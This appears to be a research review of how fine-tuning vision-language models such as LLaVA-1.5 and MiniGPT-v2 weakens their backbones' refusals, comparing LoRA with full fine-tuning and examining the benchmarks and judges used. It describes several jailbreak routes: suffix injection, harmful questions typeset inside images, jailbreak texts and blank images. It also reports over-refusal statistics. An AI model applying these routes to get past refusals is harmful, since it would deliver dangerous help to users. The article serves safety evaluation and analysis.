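# Loss of safety training when vision-language models are fine-tuned on image-text data, and LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

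## How a vision-language model is built on a chat model, and how its safety is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a street and ask what kind of vehicle is in it. Most teams that released open vision-language models in 2023 and 2024 started from a chat model, which is a large language model already trained to hold a conversation, and trained it further on images paired with text. The chat model becomes the new model's language backbone.

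Chat models usually also have some safety alignment, meaning that their developers have trained them to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care. Safety tests show that this tendency is weaker after image-text training than before, even though adding vision does not require removing it. To interpret those tests, a reader needs to know which weights the training changes and what the testers count as a refusal.

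### Three parts and two training stages

LLaVA is the standard example. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) revised it into LLaVA-1.5 six months later. Both versions have the three parts that *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes as typical of vision-language models.

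The first part is an image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, a network already trained on image-text pairs from the web. CLIP divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and produces a list of numbers (a feature vector) for each of the 576 patches. The second part is a connecting layer, which converts each feature vector into one of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The first LLaVA used a single matrix multiplication for this layer, and LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network. The last part is the language backbone, which receives the converted image vectors and the words of the user's request in one sequence and generates the answer word by word, as it would for text alone.

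The backbone of LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna v1.5, a fine-tuned Llama 2 (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024) with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Vicuna learned its chat behaviour only by imitating about 150,000 conversations that users shared on ShareGPT. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two chat models may not start out equally safe, so a vision-language model should always be compared with its own backbone.

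Training proceeds in two stages. The table gives the settings for LLaVA-1.5, taken from the work of Liu and colleagues on that version.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | frozen | frozen |
| Connecting layer | trained | trained |
| Language backbone | frozen | trained |
| Data | 558,000 image-text pairs | 665,000 instruction samples |
| Samples per update | 256 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |
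| Time on eight A100 processors | about 6 hours | about 20 hours |

In stage 1, the model receives a picture and a request to describe it briefly, and is trained to produce the picture's original caption. Training changes only the connecting layer. Liu and colleagues compare this stage to training a visual tokenizer, which converts pictures into a form the frozen language model can already process.

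Stage 2 is visual instruction tuning: supervised fine-tuning on images paired with instructions and answers. Here the backbone's own weights change, over roughly 5,200 updates. The objective is the ordinary one for language models. For an answer of L tokens (words or pieces of words) the training raises the probability

p(answer | image, request) = p(x₁ | image, request) × p(x₂ | image, request, x₁) × … × p(x_L | image, request, x₁ … x_L₋₁),

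and only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. An example in which the reference answer complies makes compliance more likely. A refusal gets reinforcement only where the data contain one.

The 665,000 samples come from ten sources, and the LLaVA team added none of them to teach refusals. The largest, with 158,000 samples, is the data from the first LLaVA. The team made it by giving a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions of photographs and the positions of the objects in them, and having it write conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions as though it could see the pictures. Another 244,000 samples are questions with an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, and 66,000 are multiple choice. The rest of the image data is captions and exercises in locating things in a picture. About 40,000 samples, 6 per cent of the total, are ShareGPT conversations with no image.

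Stage 1 keeps the backbone frozen, so a text-only request passes through the same weights as before and gives the same output. If LLaVA-1.5 refuses fewer text-only requests than Vicuna does, stage 2 must be the cause. Stage 1 can still affect how the model answers requests that include an image, because the connecting layer feeds the backbone a kind of input that its safety training did not include.

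A developer could avoid the problem for text by keeping the backbone frozen in stage 2 too, and some early models were trained this way, but it lowers quality. *Vision-Flan* (2024) trained the parts of a LLaVA-type model separately and found that tuning only the connecting layer gave significantly worse results than tuning it together with the backbone, while tuning only the backbone did about as well as tuning both. When the stage 1 connecting layer was put back into the finished models, they kept more than 90 per cent of their performance on most tasks. Most of what the model learns in stage 2 is therefore stored in the backbone, whose weights also hold the refusals.

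*LoopVL* (2026) still follows this recipe in its first stage, training on LLaVA's caption data with the encoder and backbone frozen. Later models in the LLaVA family train more parameters in the second stage. *LaCo* (2025), for example, follows the LLaVA-OneVision procedure, which first trains only the connecting layer and then every parameter, including the image encoder.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

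Researchers on vision-language models use the word "alignment" for stage 1. The term is "feature alignment" in the first LLaVA paper, "vision-language alignment" in the second, and "visual language alignment" in *LoopVL*. All three refer to image-text alignment, which maps image features into the same numerical space as words so that the backbone can use them. The "alignment data" for this are captions of ordinary photographs, which do not teach the model how to handle harmful requests.

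Safety alignment is a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Vision-language alignment concerns how the model uses images, and a model that has excellent vision-language alignment may still refuse nothing. Zong and colleagues use both senses in the same paper, writing that fine-tuning the language model achieves deeper "vision-language alignment" but breaks its established safety alignment.

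### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Stage 2 can change the backbone through full fine-tuning or LoRA, and *SVIT* (2023), which trains LLaVA on a larger set of instructions, uses both. Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the backbone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes a lot of memory because the training program has to store each weight along with its gradient and some running statistics.

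Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies an incoming vector of numbers. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W₀, untouched and adds a trained correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, which is normally far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction, and Hu and colleagues found that changing it has about the same effect as changing the learning rate, the size of each training step. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model behaves exactly like the original. Training changes only A and B.

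A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has a width of 4,096, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in one of its layers has 16.8 million weights. Full fine-tuning trains all of them. For a d × k matrix, LoRA at rank r trains r × (d + k) weights, a formula also given in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). At rank 128, that is 128 × 8,192 = 1.05 million weights, or 6.25 per cent of the full matrix. At rank 8, which that paper uses, it is about 65,500, or 0.4 per cent.

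LoRA restricts the shape of the change to a layer's output, but not its size. Matrix A reduces an incoming vector of 4,096 numbers to 128, and matrix B expands those to 4,096 again, so the correction can change the output along at most 128 directions. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. However, a large change along a few directions may disturb a model's behaviour more than a small change along thousands, so training few weights doesn't guarantee that LoRA will preserve the old refusals better. Hu and colleagues designed the method to lose little learning ability, and they report that a rank of one or two was sometimes enough for GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide, to learn a new task.

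When training ends, the developer can compute W once, store it, and discard A and B. The resulting model has the same size and speed as a fully fine-tuned one, and testers can treat both the same way. In LLaVA, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affects only the backbone, since the connecting layer gets ordinary training either way. Experimenters usually give the two methods different learning rates, so comparisons between them reflect the whole training set-up.

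### The test requests

The simplest safety test is to send the same harmful requests, as text, to a vision-language model and to its backbone, and count how many each one answers. Papers on this subject often use the same three collections of requests.

AdvBench is a list of plain instructions to do something harmful, on subjects such as cybercrime and discrimination. Zong and colleagues give its length as 500, but most of their results fit 520. For instance, a rate of 0.38 per cent matches 2 requests out of 520, but would be 1.9 out of 500. Chat models refuse nearly all of these instructions because the harm is stated openly. Zong and colleagues therefore ran the list a second time to test whether the refusals survive a crude attack, adding a sentence after each request that tells the model to begin its answer with words of eager agreement. This method, called suffix injection, exploits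 the fact that each word a model generates depends on the words before it, so a refusal is unlikely once the answer has begun by agreeing.

XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer. The safe prompts use alarming words innocently, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process. Refusing these prompts is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, calls it "exaggerated safety" and attributes it to lexical overfitting, meaning that models react to words associated with danger and overlook the meaning of the question. One variant of Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". The test needs both sets of prompts because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the unsafe ones.

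FigStep tests a model with 500 harmful questions shown as typeset text in images, typically as the heading of an empty numbered list. The questions cover ten subjects that the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta forbid. The accompanying text prompt is harmless and only asks the model to complete the list. A chat model that learned its refusals from text therefore has to recognise a harmful request from image features. A language model that takes only text cannot be tested this way, so there is no score from before the image training to compare with. A high rate of harmful answers on FigStep shows that the safety alignment fails to cover images, but not that the image training destroyed it.

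These tests are small. The unsafe half of XSTest has 200 prompts, so one answer changes the result by half a percentage point. If the true rate is near 10 per cent, the standard error is about 2 points, so a difference of about 2 points between two models is weak evidence on its own.

### Two kinds of judge

Thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, so a program called the judge decides which ones count as refusals or as harmful. One kind of judge searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". In a typical example from *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), an attack counts as successful if the answer is at least 10 characters long, is not an error message or a block by the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases anywhere. Such a judge costs nothing to run and always gives the same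 verdict on the same answer.

Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases produces errors in both directions. If a model declines in words that are not on the list, the judge records a successful attack. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), human readers checked 200 answers from 32 models and found 94 refusals, or 47 per cent. A list of 31 phrases matched 53 of these and missed 41, mostly because the model had declined indirectly. It also wrongly flagged about 4 other answers as refusals. The list therefore gave a refusal rate of under 29 per cent, which would have made the models look much less safe than they were.

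Phrase matching can also make the opposite mistake, counting an answer as a refusal because it contains a listed phrase even though it complies. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used a broader set of patterns that also matched ethical disclaimers and warnings about misuse. Matching on these patterns agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80 per cent of 200 answers and counted more refusals than they did, plausibly because some answers gave a warning and then helped. Whether phrase matching counts too many refusals or too few therefore depends on the list. The kind of request also matters. On answers to XSTest, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with human readers 90 per cent of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with one another.

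The other kind of judge is a classifier, itself a language model, that evaluates the answer in light of the request. The usual choice here is Llama-Guard, a family of such models from Meta, which labels the answer safe or unsafe. These labels can differ from the results of a phrase list, which only checks whether the model refused. For example, if a model responds to a dangerous request with muddled, irrelevant sentences, the phrase list counts a successful attack because the model did not refuse, but a good classifier would label the answer safe because it gives no harmful help.

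Classifiers also make errors. Zong and colleagues report that Llama-Guard labelled as safe an answer that complied with a request for a fake product review, which the phrase list had counted as a successful attack. Because of such misses, they used the phrase list as their main measure and put the Llama-Guard results in an appendix. Later checks mostly found the opposite error, safe answers labelled unsafe. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared a newer version, Llama-Guard-3, with human readers on 97 answers and found 94.8 per cent agreement. In all 5 disagreements, the classifier labelled the answer a successful attack and the readers judged it safe. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests models that take audio, a language-model judge labelled 43 of 500 answers unsafe that humans judged safe, and missed only 3 unsafe ones. It put the share of unsafe answers at 45 per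 cent, against 37 per cent by human count, probably because it reacted to the topic of an answer rather than its content. Classifiers that detect refusals rather than harm can also fail. Human readers checked 500 answers that the two-step judge in *The Alignment Veto* (2025) had labelled refusals, and found a substantive answer in 27 per cent of them.

The choice of judge can change a result a lot, even when the answers stay the same. For Vicuna v1.5 with 13 billion parameters, Zong and colleagues' phrase list gives 49.8 per cent successful attacks on AdvBench with the suffix, and Llama-Guard gives 65.4 per cent. On the unsafe half of XSTest, the phrase list gives the higher figure, at 5.5 per cent compared with 1.0 per cent for Llama-Guard. No constant correction can therefore convert one judge's figures into the other's.

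### Counting attack success and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in the test that a model answers, according to the chosen judge. A lower rate means a safer model. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refuses. Both rates depend on the judge. In an invented example, a tester sends 20 harmful and 10 harmless requests to a chat model, and then the same 30 to the vision-language model built on it.

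| | Chat model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refusal with a listed phrase | 17 | 11 |
| Harmful requests: refusal in other words | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful requests: irrelevant, harmless answer | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful requests: apology with a listed phrase, then harmful help | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful requests: plain harmful help | 1 | 5 |
| Attack success rate by phrase list | 3 of 20 (15%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
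| Attack success rate by a careful human reader | 1 of 20 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Harmless requests refused (over-refusal) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

The phrase list is off by the same amount for both models, so it still gives the correct rise of 25 points. But it understates the ratio. Attacks succeed six times as often after training by the human count, and less than three times as often by the phrase list. The difference between a model and its backbone is therefore better evidence of whether image-text training lowers safety than either model's figure alone.

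These errors cancel, however, only if both models refuse in similar words. Stage 2 of LLaVA-1.5 includes hundreds of thousands of one-word and one-phrase answers. If a model refused with a bare "No" after this training, where it used to apologise at length, matching against a phrase list would show a loss of safety when only the style had changed. A classifier would guard against this particular mistake, so it is useful to have results from both methods.

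The last rows of the example also show why testers should report over-refusal alongside attack success. The hypothetical vision-language model helps with more harmful requests than its backbone does, and it also refuses fewer harmless questions. It is more likely to answer in general, so a tester who looked only at the harmless questions would call the change an improvement.

Papers report over-refusal in opposite directions. Zong and colleagues give the share of safe XSTest prompts that a model answers, where higher is better, but label it attack success, a use of the term that they admit is loose. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, give the share that it refuses, where lower is better. They detect those refusals by keywords but measure attack success with Llama-Guard-3, so their two rates come from different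 kinds of judge. Figures from different papers can disagree even after conversion to a common direction. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on XSTest, the results of Zong and colleagues imply an over-refusal rate of 31.6 per cent, while Lee and colleagues report 68.0 per cent. A difference in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message, may explain the gap, as *XSTest* found that such prompts can shift this behaviour. Rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparison, even where the model and the benchmark have the same names.

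## LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 compared with the language models inside them

In an early study, Tu, Cui and colleagues (*How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, 2023) compared vision-language models with the language models inside them, using 100 harmful instructions and GPT-3.5 as the judge. They concluded that vision-language training weakens safety in most cases. Zong and colleagues (2024) later ran larger tests on three pairs of models.

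The study compared LLaVA-1.5, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, with the Vicuna v1.5 model of the same size, and MiniGPT-v2 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. The requests included no images, so only a change in the language model or in the prompt around the request could alter an answer. Each answer was stopped at 256 tokens. The temperature was set to 0, so a model always picked the most probable next token, and repeating the test should give the same answers. Other requests or another training run might still give different rates.

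Zong and colleagues used a model's default system prompt if it had one, and a generic prompt otherwise. This may weaken the comparison, because a vision-language model and its backbone would have received the same request with different instructions if their defaults differed.

MiniGPT-v2 differs from LLaVA in its training as well as its backbone. In *MiniGPT-v2*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) froze the image encoder and trained a linear connecting layer together with LoRA adapters on the backbone. (Zong and colleagues list a Q-former, a more complex connecting part, but this seems to be a mistake.) The adapters have rank 64 and modify two of the matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates words to one another. In a Llama 2 model with 32 layers, they add about 34 million trained weights, or half a per cent of the backbone.

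MiniGPT-v2's few trainable weights went through a lot of training. Chen and colleagues began with a mixture dominated by image-text pairs from the web, then used more carefully annotated data, and finished with instructions. The first stage alone took 400,000 updates of 96 samples each, or about 38 million samples. LLaVA-1.5 updates its backbone on 665,000 samples.

### Attack success before and after image training

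The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered, according to the phrase list. The LLaVA figures are for the fully fine-tuned versions. The LoRA versions answered more of the harmful requests.

| Test | Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 13B | Llama-2-Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain | 3.28 → 6.45 | 0.38 → 2.12 | 0.00 → 19.04 |
| AdvBench with suffix | 69.42 → 78.27 | 49.81 → 74.23 | 7.50 → 22.50 |
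| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 9.50 → 26.50 | 5.50 → 10.00 | 3.00 → 16.50 |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 74.00 → 91.20 | 75.20 → 85.20 | 68.40 → 88.80 |

The vision-language models answered harmful requests at a higher rate than the language models inside them in all nine comparisons, though some of the increases were small. On plain AdvBench, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna answered 2 of 520 requests and LLaVA answered 11. On the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, Vicuna answered 11 and LLaVA answered 20, an increase of less than two standard errors. At 7 billion parameters, the count on those prompts rose from 19 to 53, which is too large an increase to be explained by the choice of prompts.

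The results with the suffix depend heavily on the backbone. The smaller Vicuna already answered 69 per cent of these requests, so it had few refusals to lose. Llama-2-Chat, which had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered only 7.5 per cent. MiniGPT-v2 answered three times as many as Llama-2-Chat, but still far fewer than either Vicuna model did before image training.

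The order is different on plain requests. Llama-2-Chat refused all 520, the best result of the three backbones, but MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, answered 99, the most of the three vision-language models. A well-trained backbone therefore did not guarantee that the refusals would survive fine-tuning. MiniGPT-v2 is the only model in the table that used LoRA, but the pairs also differ in backbone, data and amount of training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method.

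### A general shift towards answering

The vision-language models also answered more of the harmless XSTest prompts (last row of the table), so over-refusal fell. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters answered 228 of the 250, compared with 185 for Vicuna. Zong and colleagues describe the overall change as an increased tendency to accept instructions, harmful or not.

The XSTest figures allow a closer look at what changed. One possibility is that the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Another is that they distinguish the two as well as before, but need a stronger sign of danger before they refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these two effects in human judgements, has a standard measure of the ability to discriminate:

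d′ = z(share of safe prompts answered) − z(share of unsafe prompts answered)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that answered safe and unsafe prompts equally often would have a d′ of zero. The rates in the table give a d′ of 1.95 for the smaller Vicuna and 1.98 for the LLaVA built on it, 2.28 for the larger Vicuna and 2.33 for its LLaVA, and 2.36 for Llama-2-Chat and 2.19 for MiniGPT-v2.

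These values hardly change, and the differences mean little with so few prompts. On XSTest, the models seem to have kept most of their ability to recognise dangerous requests but raised their threshold for refusing them. This is still a loss of safety, because a model that answers 99 AdvBench requests has a threshold that is much too high. But the result suggests that the knowledge needed for refusing is still in the network, which would make refusal easier to restore.

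The training also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from elementary science to law, which Zong and colleagues ran on the same models. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the score fell from 48.55 per cent in the backbone to 36.52 in LLaVA. For the 13-billion pair, it fell from 54.54 to 44.72. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the smaller LLaVA lost about half of its backbone's margin over chance.

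The LLaVA models scored almost the same as their backbones on AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The smaller LLaVA won 61.5 per cent of the comparisons and its Vicuna backbone won 62.5 per cent, while the larger LLaVA scored slightly higher than its backbone. The training therefore largely preserved ordinary conversational ability, but not exam knowledge or refusals. One plausible reason is that LLaVA's training data contain plenty of conversation.

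General forgetting does not explain the whole loss of safety, however. MiniGPT-v2 lost less on MMLU than either LLaVA model, falling from 45.31 to 41.43, but had the largest rise on plain AdvBench. Chen and colleagues had noticed that long image-text training can weaken conversation, so they added a text-only instruction set, Unnatural Instructions, to the last stage. Mixing in text is still normal practice. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training every part of a newer model on about a trillion tokens of image-text and text-only data, with the text-only data included to maintain its language abilities. MiniGPT-v2's results suggest that text chosen for this purpose may preserve language skills without preserving refusals. It could even make a model less safe, since Zong and colleagues found unsafe samples in the training data of both model families.

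### The same answers judged by Llama-Guard

All of these attack success rates are based on checking the answers against a list of refusal phrases. Zong and colleagues also used Llama-Guard to classify the answers to the harmful requests, with the following results.

| Test | Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 13B | Llama-2-Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain | 2.50 → 6.92 | 0.19 → 0.38 | 2.12 → 12.50 |
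| AdvBench with suffix | 80.96 → 81.15 | 65.38 → 82.14 | 3.65 → 15.00 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 1.50 → 11.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 2.00 → 6.50 |

Zong and colleagues consider the two judges generally consistent. That is true of most of the table, but three of the nine differences shrink to one answer or none. With the suffix, the smaller LLaVA gave one more unsafe answer out of 520 than Vicuna. On plain AdvBench, the larger LLaVA gave two unsafe answers, compared with one from Vicuna. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, the larger LLaVA and Vicuna gave two each.

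For the suffix attack at 7 billion parameters, the phrase list counted 407 successful attacks on LLaVA and 361 on Vicuna. Llama-Guard labelled almost the same number of answers unsafe for each model, 422 for LLaVA and 421 for Vicuna. At least 60 of Vicuna's unsafe answers must therefore have contained a refusal phrase. Perhaps Vicuna often apologised or gave a warning and then helped anyway, while LLaVA helped without the preamble. In that case, the image training removed the apologies in this test and left the amount of harmful help about the same.

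A different explanation is more likely for the larger pair on XSTest. The phrase list counted nine more answers from LLaVA than from Vicuna, and Llama-Guard flagged none of the extra ones as unsafe. LLaVA may have replied briefly or evasively without refusing. Llama-Guard may also have missed some harm, as it did with the fake product review.

Llama-Guard labelled 11 of Llama-2-Chat's answers to plain AdvBench unsafe, though every one of them contained a refusal phrase. Some of these are probably false alarms, so a difference of a point or two on this test is weak evidence. MiniGPT-v2's increase from 11 unsafe answers to 65 is far larger. MiniGPT-v2 is worse than its backbone on every test under both judges, which is the strongest evidence in the study. The evidence for LLaVA-1.5 comes from fewer results: plain AdvBench and XSTest for the smaller model, and the suffix attack for the larger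 one.

The study also includes FigStep, which puts the harmful question into an image. The two LLaVA models and MiniGPT-v2 answered 90 to 94 per cent of these questions, as measured by the phrase list. The Llama-Guard figures are 88.8 per cent for the smaller LLaVA, 88.1 per cent for the larger one and 78.5 per cent for MiniGPT-v2. Any tendency to refuse harmful questions in plain text hardly carried over to this test. The backbones have no FigStep scores for comparison.

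### A second test of the same models

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested two of these pairs again in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, using different instructions and a different judge. They had GPT-4 write 750 harmful instructions on violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. Their judge was Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human judgements of harm in these areas. They tested the language models on their own, then the vision-language models with text alone, with a blank image and with a harmful photograph that matched the instruction. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

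| Vision-language model (backbone) | Backbone | Text only | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, full fine-tuning (Vicuna v1.5) | 28.93 | 26.13 | 54.13 | 68.13 |
| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA (Llama-2-Chat) | 0.13 | 8.67 | 34.00 | 43.87 |
| MiniGPT-4, frozen backbone (Llama-2-Chat) | 0.13 | 2.80 | 8.80 | 23.47 |

Li and colleagues found no loss of safety in LLaVA-1.5 when it was given text alone. Its rate of harmful answers was slightly lower than Vicuna's, but the difference is within the margin of error. This contradicts what Zong and colleagues found for the same pair on XSTest and plain AdvBench. The choice of requests may explain the disagreement, since Vicuna answered 29 per cent of Li and colleagues' requests harmfully and only about 3 per cent of the AdvBench ones. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) later compared the two models on text and also found a markedly higher rate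 for LLaVA. The smaller LLaVA probably refuses fewer text requests than Vicuna, but the effect is modest and a reasonable test can fail to detect it.

For MiniGPT-v2, the loss appears again. Llama-2-Chat gave one harmful answer to the 750 instructions, and MiniGPT-v2 gave 65.

MiniGPT-4 happens to serve as a control because its developers kept the backbone frozen. Without an image, it should answer exactly as Llama-2-Chat does, but its rate is 2.67 points higher. The backbone's weights cannot explain this difference, which may come from a different prompt format or from random sampling of the answers. Differences in the set-up can therefore produce a gap of two or three points on their own, so gaps of that size elsewhere are weak evidence of an effect of training. The rise of 8.54 points for MiniGPT-v2 is about three times as large, so most of it probably comes from the training.

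The results with images are much worse. A plain white picture, which adds no information to the request, doubled LLaVA's rate and raised MiniGPT-4's by 6 points, although MiniGPT-4's backbone was still the original Llama-2-Chat. Image input can therefore weaken refusals even when the backbone's weights are unchanged. MiniGPT-v2 had a far higher rate than MiniGPT-4 with the same picture. This fits the idea that training the backbone makes the problem worse, though the two models also differ in their data and connecting layers.

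### Three pairs tested with images and jailbreak prompts

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) tested whether visual instruction tuning makes models less safe and more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna at 13 billion parameters, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat. The language models in the last two pairs have about 7 billion parameters.

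The team took 40 questions from an earlier study of ChatGPT, five for each of eight kinds of forbidden use. They asked each question alone and then after each of four jailbreak texts that had worked on ChatGPT, making 200 queries. The vision-language models received every query twice, once with a blank white image and once with a relevant one. The team chose the relevant image by using CLIP to find the best match for the question in LLaVA's caption data. This produced 200 answers from each language model and 400 from each vision-language model, for a total of 1,800.

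The team labelled every answer by hand as a refusal, neutral, harmful or not applicable. For example, when a question about screening job applicants by race got a reply recommending measures against discrimination, they labelled the reply neutral. A phrase list would have counted it as a successful attack. However, the team expected the vision-language models to do worse, which may have biased their labels. On 100 answers that they labelled more than once, their agreement was a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers commonly treat about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

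All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than the language models they were paired with. The difference was largest for LLaVA. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that its rate of harmful answers was 27.5 percentage points higher than Vicuna's with a jailbreak text and 6 points higher without one. Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 gave fewer harmful answers than LLaVA. In one example, the models were asked how to create and spread fake news that incites violence. Vicuna refused the plain question but answered it when a jailbreak text was added, while LLaVA answered both times.

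The figure without a jailbreak text is weak evidence. It is based on 40 plain questions, so each answer changes it by 2.5 points, and a difference of 6 points is two or three answers. The eight categories also include fairly mild topics, such as campaign material and unlicensed legal advice, which a chat model might reasonably discuss.

A more serious problem is that the vision-language models were always given an image. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used the blank image to simulate a text-only request, and they acknowledge that they did not test the models without an image. Li and colleagues found that a blank image doubled the attack success rate of the smaller LLaVA. Part of the difference from Vicuna may therefore come from the presence of an image rather than from forgetting, and this design cannot separate the two effects.

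For plain questions, a relevant picture led to more harmful answers than a blank one, but when a jailbreak text was added, the blank one led to more. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that the models' training to give answers that fit the text and picture conflicts with their safety training. A relevant picture would then make the models more likely to answer, unless a jailbreak text already had a stronger effect. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

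### How the three models were trained

The results can be interpreted as forgetting only if each vision-language model started from the language model it is paired with. The developers' papers confirm this for only one of the three pairs.

| | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Qwen-VL-Chat | InternLM-XComposer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Vicuna 13B | Qwen-Chat 7B | InternLM2-Chat 7B |
| Built on | Vicuna v1.5 13B | Qwen-7B | InternLM2-7B-Chat-SFT |
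| Training of the backbone | full fine-tuning | full training | full fine-tuning at a low learning rate |
| Use of LoRA | none | none | for image tokens only |

Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen-Chat are separate chat versions of the same pretrained base model, Qwen-7B. To make Qwen-VL-Chat, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen-VL*, added vision to the base model, trained the whole model on images and text, and then tuned the language model and connecting layer on 350,000 instruction samples. Qwen-VL-Chat never had Qwen-Chat's safety training, so it could not have lost it. The comparison shows that Qwen-VL-Chat is less safe than Qwen-Chat, perhaps because its instruction data included fewer refusals.

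InternLM-XComposer2 and InternLM2-Chat are closer to a matched pair of vision-language model and underlying language model. *InternLM-XComposer2* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) started from a chat model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If the InternLM2-Chat in the comparison received further safety training after that point, as its different name may indicate, the vision-language model would again lack that training because it never had it, not because fine-tuning on image-text data removed it.

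This model is also the only one of the three with any LoRA in it, in an unusual form that Dong and colleagues call Partial LoRA. A layer with weights W₀ and bias b handles the two kinds of token differently:

text token: W₀x + b

image token: W₀x + BAx + b

B and A are low-rank matrices (rank 256), and text-only requests never pass through them. In the first stage, Dong and colleagues kept W₀ frozen, so the model's handling of text stayed the same. In the second stage, they trained W₀ along with the image encoder and the low-rank matrices. To preserve the model's language abilities, they set the backbone's learning rate to a fifth of the general one and took 10 per cent of the data from InternLM2's own fine-tuning set. Any change in how the model answers plain text must therefore come from training W₀ directly.

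None of the three models is therefore a LoRA variant in the usual sense, and the study offers no evidence on whether LoRA preserves refusals better or worse than full fine-tuning. Its main addition to the findings of Zong and colleagues is that human readers, using jailbreak prompts and images, also found the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model less safe than Vicuna.

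## Harmful samples in LLaVA's training data, and retraining without them

LLaVA-1.5 refuses fewer harmful requests than Vicuna, and one possible cause is harmful text in LLaVA's training data. Zong and colleagues searched the data with Llama-Guard, which labelled 247 samples unsafe. They then retrained LLaVA-1.5 without those samples to see how much of Vicuna's safety it would keep.

### Where the harmful text came from

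Language models generated much of LLaVA's training text. The ShareGPT conversations are between real users and ChatGPT. Some users tried jailbreak prompts, and ChatGPT sometimes complied. Liu and colleagues removed invalid conversations and cut long ones off at 2,048 tokens, but neither step targets harmful content. GPT-4 may also have produced some unsafe text in LLaVA-Instruct, the data it generated for the first LLaVA.

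The flagged samples include sexually explicit material, derogatory remarks about religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. Zong and colleagues print five examples. Three are text conversations: a sexual role play, an insulting article and a song about drugs. In the other two, the user asks about an image. One user describes part of a picture in obscene words, and the answer gives its coordinates. The other asks whether a person is naked, and the answer is yes. Neither answer provides harmful help, and none of the five examples explains how to commit a crime, whereas many AdvBench prompts request such explanations.

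The 247 flagged samples are 0.037 per cent of the 665,000 in the training set. At 128 samples per update, one came up about once every 21 updates, and the model trained on each one only once.

The real number of harmful samples is probably higher, as Zong and colleagues acknowledge, because Llama-Guard misses some. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran three other moderation tools on 100 examples that they had confirmed by hand were harmful. The tools flagged only 17 to 27 per cent of the answers, while GPT-4 with a detailed rubric flagged all 100. Llama-Guard's own miss rate on LLaVA's data is unknown.

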